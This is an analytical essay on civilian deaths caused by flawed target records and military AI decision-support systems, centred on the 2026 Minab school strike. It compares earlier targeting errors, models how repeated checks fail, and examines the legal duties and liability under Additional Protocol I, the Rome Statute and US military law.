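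The September reports differ from the March accounts. According to Erfan, Bloomberg found that Pentagon investigators blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, published by the French technology site Developpez, also lists faulty intelligence and old images, and names Maven as the system that staff had used too much. Both headlines blame AI more heavily than the findings do, in which it is one contributing factor. Erfan's newsletter also campaigns against the Trump administration. Still, the two summaries agree on the main finding, and the investigators had by then interviewed people involved in the strike, while the officials who spoke in March had only preliminary results.

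Much of the disagreement comes from not separating the origin of the mistake from the failure to catch it. AI did not cause the wrong record, because the building's military label was out of date by 2017 at the latest, when Project Maven was just beginning and Claude did not exist. But staff may have trusted software to do work that, according to Erfan, used to take human analysts hours. If analysts spent some of those hours looking at the building, the faster process removed a check.

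This could happen as follows, although no public account gives such detail for Minab. An officer asks the software for naval targets near the coast. It finds a building that the database lists as a naval facility, ranks it and writes a short summary of its military value. The summary is seconds old and reads well, but the intelligence in it may date from before 2016. If the software then drafts a legal justification from the same record, the officer has a ranking, a summary and a legal argument that agree because they all repeat the same error in that record.

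Claude or Maven could have corrected the record only if they had other information and someone had instructed them to check for conflicts. An image model built to find missile launchers will not flag a playground unless its developers have included that category. Whether AI would have avoided the mistake also depends on how people used it. A program that compared images from 2013 and 2026 might well have found the fence and the sports field, and Semafor's sources may be right that it would have done better than the analysts. But the forces that hit the school already had AI in their targeting system, and it was no protection if nobody used it for this comparison.

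The division of work also makes responsibility harder to assign. Palantir, which supplies the Maven Smart System, can fairly argue that it did not write the wrong record in the DIA's database. It is harder for the company to disclaim responsibility for how the software presents a record. The software's designers and the military together decide whether an officer sees the date of the intelligence beside the target, and whether an overdue check blocks the next step or only adds a warning that the officer can dismiss.

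By November, Palantir was emphasising the protection of civilians to customers and politicians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). The value of any feature meant to protect civilians will depend on where its data come from. If analysts had never entered the Minab school as a protected site, a program that compared the target lists with the no-strike list would not have detected the error. Semafor reports that information about the school was publicly available, so a comparison with outside sources would have been more likely to detect the error.

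Investigators would need to publish the system's records of how the school came onto the list, what Maven displayed about the age of the intelligence, and how long an officer spent on the target to establish what AI contributed. If the school came from a list planners had drawn up years earlier and nobody opened the target in Maven, the argument that people relied too much on AI would be much weaker. If an officer accepted the target from a ranked list within seconds, the September account would be right.

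### Cuts in civilian protection

The reports also blame two staff shortages, the first among people who work to protect civilians. In 2018 Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a centre to develop training and doctrine for reducing civilian deaths, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, approved a wider action plan in 2022. His successor, Pete Hegseth, "dramatically scaled back" the Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians, Michigan Public reported. Wes Bryant, a former targeting specialist and former senior adviser in the programme, told ProPublica that he kept thinking about what might have been different.

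The cuts came too late to have caused the error in the school's record. The record was already wrong when Austin signed his plan, and nobody corrected it in the following years, when the programme still had his support. A centre that writes doctrine and trains people would not normally examine one building in Minab. The cuts are a more plausible cause of the failure at the last stage. A specialist assigned to look for civilians near the targets might have noticed a school next to a naval base, or insisted that commanders respond to the warnings. To do so, the specialist would have needed to see the target list and have the authority to delay a strike.

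The shortage of people who prepare targets began long before Hegseth took office. Jack Shanahan, a retired three-star general who led Project Maven in its early years, said that the career field had declined over two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism. In 2017 he could already barely find people for the work. Counterterrorism units follow a few suspects closely, but a war against a state requires current records on thousands of buildings. Restoring the civilian-protection staff would therefore not by itself supply enough analysts to keep those records current.

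Shanahan, who did much to bring AI into American targeting, did not accept the shortage of analysts as an excuse. He said that nothing could justify a command's failure to check its own intelligence. His judgement is fair, because Central Command could have attacked fewer targets on the first day.

### The unpublished investigation

The military normally assesses the damage from a strike in three phases. The first two establish whether the weapon hit the target and what it destroyed. Staff finished both within a week of the Minab strike. In the third, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant images and intelligence to work out what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said commanders had not ordered this phase by early July, and the sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike.

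The sources suspected a political motive. In 2025 a third-phase assessment by the DIA had undermined Trump's public statements about the damage to Iran's nuclear sites, and Hegseth later dismissed the agency's director. An American official gave Cohen a different explanation, saying the Pentagon wanted to replace the third phase with an investigation independent of Central Command and of the agencies that had played a part in the strike.

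The official has a point about independence, because the DIA would have been examining an error in its own database. But one of Cohen's sources replied that the two reviews could have run at the same time, and the independent investigation could have checked the DIA's work. Searching the target database for similar mistakes was also more urgent than assigning blame, because the war was continuing.

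The independent investigator, a general from outside Central Command, submitted a first version of the report in April. On 19 May, Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In July, the official told Cohen that Central Command still needed to examine what had happened, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. That month, about two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account. Stewart and Ali also reported the pressure from Congress in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

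In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to withhold the report until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). There was still no sign of its release in early December. Human Rights Watch has called for a war crimes investigation, which would need much of the same evidence.

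The secrecy also kept information from people who could have used it immediately. Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what investigators learned from the officers involved and let only a handful of people see it, while other commanders were still ordering strikes in Iran. Those commanders may have been using records as old as the school's, without knowing which checks had failed in the Minab strike.

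## What the cases have in common and where they differ

In almost all of the strikes described so far, the weapon hit the point someone had chosen, but people were wrong about what was there. The table compares the incidents but leaves out SKYNET, Maven's image labels and the stock records, because no public evidence ties a particular death to any of them.

| Case | Error in the record | System | Last routine check that could have caught it | Why it did not | Role of AI | Strength of evidence |
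|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, 1999 | False location for the arms office, old address for the embassy | Target folder, target database, no-strike list | Search for protected sites near the aimpoint | Every database that listed the embassy had the old address | None | Strong on the error, though China disputes that it was an accident |
| Kandahar, 2001 | The receiver's own position taken for the target's | Handheld GPS receiver | Comparison with the position given to the previous aircraft | The format had changed and the controller did not notice the reset | None | Moderate: one unnamed official, but the account fits where the bomb fell |
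| Takhar, 2010 | A phone tied to the wrong man | Phone records, kill-or-capture list | Asking people who knew either man | Analysts treated the second name as an alias | None known | Strong, though the US military disputes it |
| Kunduz, 2015 | Correct entry that nobody consulted | No-strike list | Headquarters' look at the coordinates before firing | Nobody compared them with the list | None known | Strong on the sequence, mostly from the military's own inquiry |
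| British leak, 2022 | List exposed to a possible enemy | Relocation spreadsheet | Search for hidden data before sending | The hidden rows went unnoticed | None known | Strong on the leak, weak on any killing |
| Aid convoy in Gaza, 2024 | Plan not passed on, or not read | Deconfliction | New identification of each vehicle | Officers fired without one | None known | Fairly strong, but dependent on Israeli military evidence |
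| Lavender, from 2023 | Loose label, phones tied to the wrong people | Scores for Gaza's residents | An officer's review of each name | It reportedly took about 20 seconds | Central, according to the officers; the IDF denies it | Disputed: mostly unnamed officers |
| Minab, 2026 | Out-of-date function for a building | Target database | New vetting of old intelligence | Commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings | Disputed, reportedly one cause of several | Strong on US responsibility, weaker on the reasons |

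In half of these cases, somebody on the attacking side already had the information that would have prevented the deaths. American diplomats had visited the embassy in Belgrade, the no-strike list included the hospital, Southern Command had the convoy's plan, and an analyst had noticed the school. More intelligence would have helped little unless somebody connected it to the strike. Takhar was different because the correct answer may not have been in any military file, so someone had to go and ask for it.

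AI has no known part in six of the eight cases, and those six include every kind of record error: records that were false, outdated, overlooked, attached to the wrong thing or exposed. This mostly supports *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026), which argues that the fault is in how the military chooses targets. It also warns that if AI lets one operator attack more targets, the same error rate will produce more mistaken strikes.

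The evidence is weakest in the two cases where AI may have mattered, partly because they are recent and perhaps also because the records are poor. In March 2026 a US military spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific airstrikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with Katrina Manson's report that Maven tags every piece of data. Perhaps the tags exist and nobody has linked them to individual strikes. Either way, "none known" in the table describes only the public evidence, and for recent strikes it does not mean "none".

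### Three checks of one record

A simple model shows how misleading it can be to count checks. All of its inputs are illustrative.

Suppose that 30 of 1,000 proposed targets rest on wrong records. Three offices examine every target, and the first catches 80 percent of the errors. If the two later offices work independently, each catches 80 percent of the errors that reach it. If they only reread the record that the first office approved, they catch nothing new.

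| How the three offices work | Calculation | Wrong targets that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, each catching 80% | 30 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.24 |
| Independently but in haste, each catching 50% | 30 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | 3.75 |
| The later two reread the same record | 30 × 0.2 | 6 |
| In haste, and the later two reread the same record | 30 × 0.5 | 15 |

An average of 0.24 is about one mistaken target in every four lists of this size. Rereading raises that average 25-fold, more than haste alone does. In all four situations, the commander sees three approvals beside each target and cannot tell from them whether to expect almost no mistaken targets or 15.

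A fourth office that rereads the record would change nothing. If one of the rereading offices checked new evidence instead and caught 80 percent of the errors that reached it, the 6 would fall to 1.2. A force with few analysts would therefore do better to give one of them a new source of evidence than to add more approvals based on the same record.

Even checks that use separate sources can miss the same errors. Suppose that 24 of the 30 errors are obvious to anyone who looks and 6 are impossible to see from above, such as a clinic that has moved into a storehouse without changing the outside. The first office still catches 80 percent. The other two can take their own satellite pictures and find none of the remaining 6, just as if they had reread the record. To be independent in the sense the calculation requires, a check must be able to catch errors that the earlier ones could not, which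 in this case means a telephone call or a person on the ground.

In the model, the number of wrong records is also fixed, but in reality it grows. If a site has a 1 percent chance of changing its use each year, the chance that an initially correct record is wrong after *t* years is 1 − 0.99^*t*. American commands are supposed to review the target lists in their standing plans at least every three years, by which time the chance is 3.0 percent, or 30 sites in 1,000. After seven years, the reported age of the imagery behind the Minab strike, it is 6.8 percent, or 68 sites. Three offices that all consult seven-year-old images will miss every change made since the images were taken, however carefully they work.

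The 1 percent figure is not a measurement. Storehouses near a front line may change hands every month, while a missile silo may stay a silo for 40 years. At 3 percent a year, 19 percent of the records would be wrong after seven years. Many changes would put no civilians at risk, such as when an army abandons a depot and nobody moves in.

### How often misidentification kills civilians

There is no published figure for the share of target records that are wrong. The nearest evidence is on misidentification, where forces attack civilians or civilian buildings they believe to be military. Wrong records can cause this, but so can other errors, such as a soldier mistaking a farmer's tool for a rifle.

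The best set of documents comes from a *New York Times* investigation, *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021). Khan used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 American assessments of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible. Its records attributed only 4 percent of cases to misidentification, but at the sites Khan's team visited, misidentification accounted for 17 percent of incidents and nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries.

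The 17 percent seems to be based on the 35 credible cases in which the team could find both the exact place and survivors. That would be six incidents, so sampling error alone means the true share could be anywhere from about 8 to 33 percent. The sites were also not a random sample. Still, there is good reason to think the military's 4 percent is too low. In 1,311 assessments, its investigators visited one site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. They relied mostly on aerial video, which often had the same gaps that had misled the people who approved the strike.

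In January 2017, a strike in Mosul killed sixteen civilians in three family homes. Planners had identified the target as a single house used as a headquarters for foreign fighters, and they expected no civilian deaths. Three Islamic State buildings down the street were untouched. The military reviewed 82 seconds of footage, saw no civilians and rejected the report of civilian deaths. It acknowledged them in September 2020, after years of questions from the newspaper. Because the assessment had repeated the planners' mistake, the strike could not appear in the statistics as a misidentification.

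Bad records also distorted the count more directly. Of the reports the military found not credible, it rejected more than half because its strike logs showed no matching attack or too many possible ones. Khan found many incomplete or inaccurate logs, and the coalition often knew about the problems.

A few of the files describe errors very similar to those in the table. In Tabqa, Syria, in March 2017, the intelligence on each of two supposed headquarters came from a single report that was months old, and the strikes on them and two other targets killed at least ten civilians. Elsewhere, a school, a bakery and a hospital lost the protection of the no-strike list because the military wrongly believed that only the enemy was using them.

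Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser, has studied the same problem at CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military. His 2018 CNA paper attributes about half of all civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, restate the finding as about half of incidents, which is a different measure because the number of casualties varies by incident. Neither paper gives the number of Afghan cases behind the finding. Crootof mentions the figure of one half alongside the roughly 2,000 incidents that Lewis and his colleagues have analysed, but those incidents come from several wars, not just Afghanistan.

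Much of the gap between half and 4 or even 17 percent probably comes from the kind of fighting. In Afghanistan, troops on the ground often fired at people who seemed to threaten them, and CNA's examples include a group of girls cutting grass with sickles. The files from Iraq and Syria concern air attacks, many of which killed bystanders near a real target. But undercounting may also contribute. In a dissenting footnote to an official 2018 study, Lewis warned that the military would systematically undercount misidentifications when it had few troops on the ground, and the Mosul case suggests he was right.

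All of these figures cover only strikes that harmed civilians, or reports of such strikes. An earlier sample offers limited evidence about strikes in general. GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War* reports that Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. If 17 percent of those deadly strikes involved misidentification, that would be about 34 in every 1,000 strikes, more than twice the worst result in the model. This is a guess from two small samples, and it can't serve as an error rate for target databases because most strikes in that war were planned in minutes or hours, often against a car or a man on a video screen with no database record.

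### Whether chained algorithms compound their errors

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argued in the Democracy Now! interview *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* that linking AI systems together makes such mistakes more likely. She said armed forces use a series of algorithms rather than one killer robot, and that each algorithm has its own flaws and feeds its results to the next.

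One clear example comes from an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military, which used language models to translate intercepted Arabic. A model mistranslated a word for "payment" as "payload", and people ended up on a target list. Someone caught the mistake. Otherwise, a later program that ranked suspects or looked up their addresses would have treated the translation as correct.

The arithmetic supports Khlaaf when every step must be right and no later step can reject an earlier result, as in the Lavender example of the name, the phone and the house. If four such steps were each 60 percent reliable, with independent errors, the result would be right 13 percent of the time. Khlaaf put the baseline accuracy of these systems at 30 to 60 percent, without naming a study, and separately described generative AI as often about 50 percent accurate. Neither figure means much unless the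 task is specified. Her range resembles the Maven results published in 2024, which measured object recognition and are now out of date, so it would be a mistake to apply it to translation or to current models in general.

Chaining steps can help when a later step removes errors made by an earlier one. In the SKYNET example with 100 couriers, a second check that used different information raised the share of correct flags from about 1 percent to about half. But each extra filter also discards real targets. If one program finds 80 percent of the military buildings in satellite images, and a second independently recognises 80 percent of those from radio signals, together they miss more than a third of the buildings.

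If the second program reads only the first one's summary, the share of correct flags does not rise, but the list looks as if two systems had confirmed it. Something like this may have happened at Minab. Khlaaf's warning fits this arrangement very well, but it is too strong as a general claim about chains of programs.

Lewis and Ilachinski propose several programs that would add information an earlier step did not have, instead of just passing along its evidence. One would compare the images behind a collateral damage estimate with newer ones and flag changes such as extra vehicles beside a building. They note that no standard tool checks for such changes between the estimate and the attack. Another would warn operators who started out following a fighter's vehicle that they were now following a different one. As of 2022, these were proposals rather than test results.

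Buying a second program from another company does not guarantee that it will catch what the first one misses. Crootof describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which eight Marines got past a system trained to recognise Marines. Some somersaulted, some hid under a cardboard box and one pretended to be a fir tree. Another model trained on the same pictures of walking people would probably have missed them too.

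### People checking machines

Khlaaf also doubts that having a person make the final decision offers much protection, because people tend to accept a machine's conclusion even when other information contradicts it. She argues that this automation bias, under the pressure of war, makes the distinction between a decision-support system and an autonomous weapon "pretty superficial in practice".

Two accidents with air-defence systems fit her description. In 1988, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people, and Crootof calls automation bias a primary cause. By her account, the ship's combat system marked the airliner with the icon of a fighter, and the crew fired even though a fighter is half the airliner's size. In Iraq in 2003, a Patriot battery classified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. According to CNA, the operator ordered the battery into its operating mode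 without examining the track, and the system fired automatically a few seconds later, killing the pilot. An early-warning aircraft had already reported the jet as friendly, but the Patriot system had not matched that report to its own track. The accident closely resembles Kunduz because the operator trusted a wrong classification while another system held the right one.

Accidents cannot show how often people catch wrong advice, because nobody investigates when a sceptical operator prevents a crash. Their causes are also hard to separate. For example, a crew that expected an attack might have misjudged the airliner even without any icon.

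Approval rates are not a much better measure. In the model above, 970 of the 1,000 targets are correct, so an officer who accepted every one without reading it would be right 97 percent of the time but catch none of the 30 errors. A conscientious officer can develop the same habit after months of good recommendations, and reviewers get less practice at rejecting targets as the software becomes more accurate.

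People can also fail as independent checks when no machine is advising them. In November 2016 an American task force in Syria received a report of an explosives factory near Raqqa. Operators then saw white bags, which they took for ammonium nitrate, and after a first strike they saw what they took for secondary explosions. Each observation seemed to confirm the report. Khan found that the military's own review contradicted nearly all of it: analysts detected no ammonium nitrate, the explosions were reflections from a nearby building, and the factory was probably a cotton gin. The operators had interpreted each observation in light of the original report. Such confirmation bias can make separate sources almost equivalent to a single shared one.

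A careful reviewer does not help either if the warning never reaches the people making the decision. In Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in February 2010, analysts watching drone video told the drone's crew that there were children in a group of vehicles. The crew did not pass this on to the troops who made the decision, and the attack caused 23 civilian casualties.

Lewis concludes from such cases that the moment before firing is a bad time to rely on human judgement. From 2009 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan did more of the work before operations began, for instance by establishing what normal civilian activity looked like. Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20 percent within the first year, and the 2018 paper found that this approach did not appear to hinder the missions. The war changed in other ways during those years, so the new rules may not account for the whole fall. The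 results are still evidence against the assumption that more checking must mean less military success.

Armed forces could measure how many errors their reviewers catch by planting known ones in an exercise. If staff reviewed 1,000 practice targets, including 50 with false records, and caught 40 of the 50, the true detection rate would probably lie between 67 and 89 percent. Repeating the exercise at wartime speed would replace the model's invented drop from 80 to 50 percent with a measured change. Some of the planted errors would have to agree with every file the reviewers can open, because reviewers missed errors of that kind in Belgrade.

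## Rules for systems that are not classed as weapons

Most rules on military technology apply to weapons, but hardly any of the systems that failed in these cases are classed as weapons. American policy requires lawyers to review a missile such as the Tomahawk before the military buys it, but not the database that labelled the school in Minab as a military target. Other rules apply to the attack itself, whatever tools the attacker used.

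### Article 36 and "means of warfare"

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, sets the main international rule on new military technology. Its Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires "a new weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A missile clearly needs this review, but lawyers disagree about whether decision-support systems do, because the treaty does not define "means" or "method".

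There are good arguments for including them. The two words must add something to "weapon", or the drafters would not have needed them. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross reads the article as covering the way armed forces use weapons, including their operating procedures. An army that starts bombing people because software has scored them highly has arguably adopted a new method, even if its aircraft and bombs have not changed. A narrow reading would also let armed forces avoid review by keeping software off the weapon itself. Lawyers must review target-recognition software carried on a missile, but they could ignore the same program on a server at headquarters.

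One argument against requiring legal reviews of these systems is that almost anything can influence an attack, including maps and weather forecasts, and military lawyers cannot review it all. Another is that reviewers can test the effects of a bomb's blast, but a database has no effect until somebody acts on it, and that person already has legal duties. Very few databases would be unlawful in themselves.

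A sensible rule would require a review of any system whose normal output picks out a particular person or object to attack. Lavender would need a review if the Israeli officers described it correctly, and so would Maven's image detections when officers use them to nominate targets. Weather forecasts and stock records would not need one. The American target database, MIDB, is a borderline case because it lists what forces may attack but doesn't recommend attacks.

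Even under a broad reading, reviews would catch only some of the faults in these cases. Lawyers reviewing Lavender could have asked who counted as a "Hamas operative" in the training data. But a review of MIDB when it was new in the 1980s would have found nothing wrong with an entry for a naval building in Minab. During the war in Ukraine, developers retrained Maven's algorithms overnight, and no legal team could repeat a full review that quickly.

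A bigger limit is that the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined Additional Protocol I. Of the states whose systems failed in the eight cases compared earlier, only Britain is bound by Article 36, and the British case involved a spreadsheet. The United States reviews weapons under its own policy. States do not have to publish their reviews, so it is hard to establish which states review decision-support systems.

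The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, has the widest coverage but is not legally binding. It counts both decision support and software for finance and payroll as military AI capabilities, and it calls for steps such as legal reviews to keep all these capabilities within the law.

### American, British and European rules

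The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers two kinds of weapon system. Autonomous systems can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Semi-autonomous systems should engage only targets that an operator has selected, but they may point out possible targets to the operator and rank the selected ones.

The Maven Smart System does much the same, but it could belong in the second group only if it is a "weapon system", because both definitions begin with that term and the directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. The Pentagon could argue that Maven is only a map with data on it. That argument gets weaker as the software takes over more of the process, since users can now order strikes in it. Maven's status as a programme of record concerns the budget and does not determine whether it is a weapon system.

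Even if the directive applied, Maven would not have to meet its toughest requirement. Many autonomous weapons need special approval from senior officials, but semi-autonomous systems are exempt. The developers would still have to test the software under realistic conditions. Such a test could reveal overconfidence like that of the Air Force's experimental targeting program, but it would not correct an old entry in MIDB.

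Britain's rules are broader. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies to AI across defence, whether or not it is part of a weapon. Senior officers in each major part of the ministry are responsible for how AI is used there, and project teams must assess the ethical risks. A British version of Lavender would fall under the directive. But JSP 936 is an internal instruction, so an outsider harmed by a British system could not simply sue under it.

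It also covers only AI, so it would not have applied to the Excel file of Afghan applicants, which fell under ordinary data protection law. The Information Commissioner, who enforces that law, fined the ministry £350,000 in December 2023 for exposing Afghans' email addresses in 2021, but took no further action over the much larger leak of 2022.

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU must still meet the Act's requirements for the model, but those requirements do not cover an officer's use of it in a targeting cell.

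### Duties that apply to every attack

An attacker has the same legal duties whether a target came from a paper map or an AI model. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires those who plan or decide on an attack to:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is military;
- take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods;
- refrain if they expect excessive harm to civilians;
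- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

These duties also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, according to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a March 2026 legal analysis of the Minab strike. Britain understands "feasible" to mean what is practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations, so more checking is required when there is more time. At Kunduz, the staff at Bagram had one minute, enough to compare the gunship's coordinates with the no-strike list but not to gather new intelligence.

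Just Security applies four principles to Minab: military necessity, distinction between civilian and military objects, proportionality and precaution. An officer with a wrong record can believe he has satisfied the first three. If the record describes an empty naval building, destroying it seems useful, it seems to be a lawful target, and the expected civilian harm is close to zero. Only the duty to take precautions requires him to check whether the record is true.

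The Pentagon could hardly argue that verifying a fixed target was infeasible before a war that the United States chose to start, especially when the school had had an online presence for years. Just Security concludes that planners who relied on such old data probably broke the duty to verify, whatever they believed about the building. That conclusion is convincing, and later reports that commanders bypassed warnings about the age of the intelligence strengthen it.

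Article 52 also requires attackers, when in doubt, to presume that a place normally used by civilians, such as a school, is not serving a military purpose. In 2023 the Pentagon revised its Law of War Manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. But a wrong record can defeat these presumptions, because an officer who reads "naval facility" has no doubt about the site's purpose. An alert that the intelligence has expired should count as a reason for doubt. Otherwise, the presumption protects only the places that the database already describes correctly.

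It is less clear whether these duties cover the upkeep of records in peacetime. Article 57 addresses people who plan or decide on attacks, and an analyst who neglected an Iranian entry in 2019 was doing neither. Lawfare, a legal publication, argues that the United States could be in violation if it failed to take necessary measures such as keeping its no-strike lists up to date. The duty probably applies to the database indirectly. Nobody has to correct every record in advance, but a commander who has not done so must check the targets before attacking them, or not attack.

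These rules would offer little protection to some victims in the earlier cases. The rules protect civilians, so they would not have helped the American soldiers at Kandahar. In the British leak, they would bind the Taliban, who might use the list, but not the ministry that lost it.

#### An honest mistake and a second missile

Lawyers also disagree about whether an honest mistake breaks the rule of distinction. Just Security treats the rule as objective, so a strike aimed at a school is a violation even if everyone involved believed it was a barracks. On the American view, a strike is lawful if the attacker reasonably and in good faith believed the target was military. Suppose an army left a building one evening and a clinic moved in overnight, a few hours after the attacker had carefully checked the target. A strike the next morning would be lawful on the American view, while on the objective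 view it would be a violation for which the attacker deserved little blame. The American view is fairer to the officer, but it makes a strike's legality depend on how carefully the force checked. The neglected checks at Minab therefore matter on both views, because they affect either how much blame is due or whether the strike was lawful.

UN investigators found that two missiles hit the school a short time apart, and that the second struck the upper floor after children had moved there (YAC News, *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes*, 2026). Just Security counts three missiles. If planners had programmed the later missiles in advance, nobody could have used what the first explosion revealed to stop them. The duty to cancel an attack applies only once the error becomes apparent, so a force that releases every missile before observing the first strike gives up its chance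 to comply.

### The UN finding of a war crime

The UN Human Rights Council created its fact-finding mission on Iran in 2022 to investigate the government's repression of protests. In September 2026 the mission also reported on two strikes of 28 February, one on the school in Minab and the other on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. It found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks in both places, according to *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), a UN News report reprinted by Global Issues. US Central Command had denied in March that it struck Lamerd on 28 February.

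The UN mission found that the United States had not updated its targeting databases or confirmed that the building at Minab was military, and concluded that these failures went beyond negligence. Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the mission's conclusion that the United States was "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and acted recklessly.

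Lawyers who were not defending the strike still had doubts about the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) found its legal analysis unconvincing. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the mission could have said more to make a convincing case.

One difficulty is the term "indiscriminate", which under Additional Protocol I covers attacks "not directed at a specific military objective". The mission, as quoted by YAC News, found that the school building was the intended point of impact. The term literally fits, since the school was not a military objective, but lawyers more often use it for attackers who hardly aim at all, such as a militia that fires rockets into a town. A precise strike on the wrong building looks more like an attack on a civilian object, which is a crime under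 the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) only if it is intentional.

Proving what American officers knew is also difficult. Sara Hossain, who chairs the mission, described its sources to the Council in UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). They included interviews with 73 witnesses, satellite images, video, expert information and 75 documents from the Iranian government, and she said the findings captured only part of what had happened. Such sources can establish that a missile hit a recognisable school, but the evidence of what the officers knew is mostly in American files. CNN's report about the bypassed warnings is better evidence of their knowledge, but it relies on unnamed officials. Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this law cannot give the public the legal clarity it wants immediately after an attack kills civilians.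 Minab fits his argument because the legal answer depends on records that the Pentagon has not released.

Amnesty International USA argues that the strike was at best a shameful intelligence failure, and that it was reckless and indiscriminate if the military knew where the school was and attacked without taking all feasible precautions. It calls the strike a serious breach of the law either way. This conclusion is safer than the mission's because a breach by the state does not require proof of what one officer was thinking.

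### When a mistake is a crime

Most of the disagreement is about the mental state that a war crime requires. The Rome Statute normally requires intent and knowledge. Just Security wrote that a prosecution under it was unlikely to succeed on the facts known in March, because nobody in the chain seemed to have known the building was a school. But the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in 2003, in the case of General Stanislav Galić, that attacking civilians recklessly can count as attacking them "wilfully". The mission's finding is much easier to defend under the tribunal's standard than under the Rome Statute's.

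American military law has a lesser offence, dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice. A prosecutor has to prove only that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to perform it. The table applies the three standards to four invented officers who each approve a strike on a school.

| What the officer did | Rome Statute | Yugoslavia tribunal's standard | Article 92 |
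|---|---|---|---|
| Checked recent images, but the school had moved in overnight | No crime | No crime | No offence |
| Never looked at the date of the intelligence | No crime | No crime | Possible offence |
| Saw a warning that the record might be wrong and ignored it | Probably no crime | Possible war crime | Probable offence |
| Knew the building was a school | War crime | War crime | Offence, though graver charges would apply |

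If CNN's sources are right, some officers in the Minab case resemble the third one. How close the resemblance is depends on whether the warnings were about the school's own entry or the target list in general.

A trial is unlikely. The Singapore broadcaster CNA's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) notes that the UN mission cannot bring criminal cases. "Reasonable grounds" would be enough for an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court, but a conviction needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the court, and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council.

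### When no one person knew enough

The analyst who noted the Minab school in 2019 did not plan the attack, and the commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings may not have known about the school.

A state is responsible for its armed forces as a whole, even when knowledge is divided in this way. The United States can therefore have broken the duty to verify even if each officer was only slightly careless. In criminal law, however, prosecutors cannot combine the analyst's knowledge with the commander's decision to convict either man. The mission stated that "the US" was aware of the risk, but to bring a criminal charge, prosecutors would have to identify a person who was aware.

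Commanders can sometimes be guilty of crimes their subordinates committed. Just Security considers this unlikely at Minab unless someone had specifically warned the commanders that the label was wrong. Its test is whether a commander knew or consciously disregarded clear information, but the Rome Statute uses that wording for civilian superiors. Military commanders can be liable for crimes they should have known about. This lower standard makes little difference here because a subordinate must first have committed a crime, and one who trusted the database probably did not.

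That leaves dereliction of duty, which Just Security considers the most realistic charge. But Article 92 applies only to people in uniform, so it would not cover a civilian analyst who failed to update an entry, or a software company employee who designed a warning that officers could dismiss with a click. A court-martial could also punish the most junior person whose name is on the file, even though more senior people decided to attack with old intelligence.

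States must at least investigate credible allegations of serious violations. UN human rights experts raised this duty over Minab in a July 2026 letter to Israel (OHCHR, 2026), although the missile was American. Just Security says the law requires a publicly disclosed investigation. The rule it cites requires states to investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute, but does not mention publication. The Pentagon could therefore meet much of its formal duty while keeping the report secret, and other armed forces would then learn nothing from it about how to avoid the same mistake.

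### Talks at the United Nations

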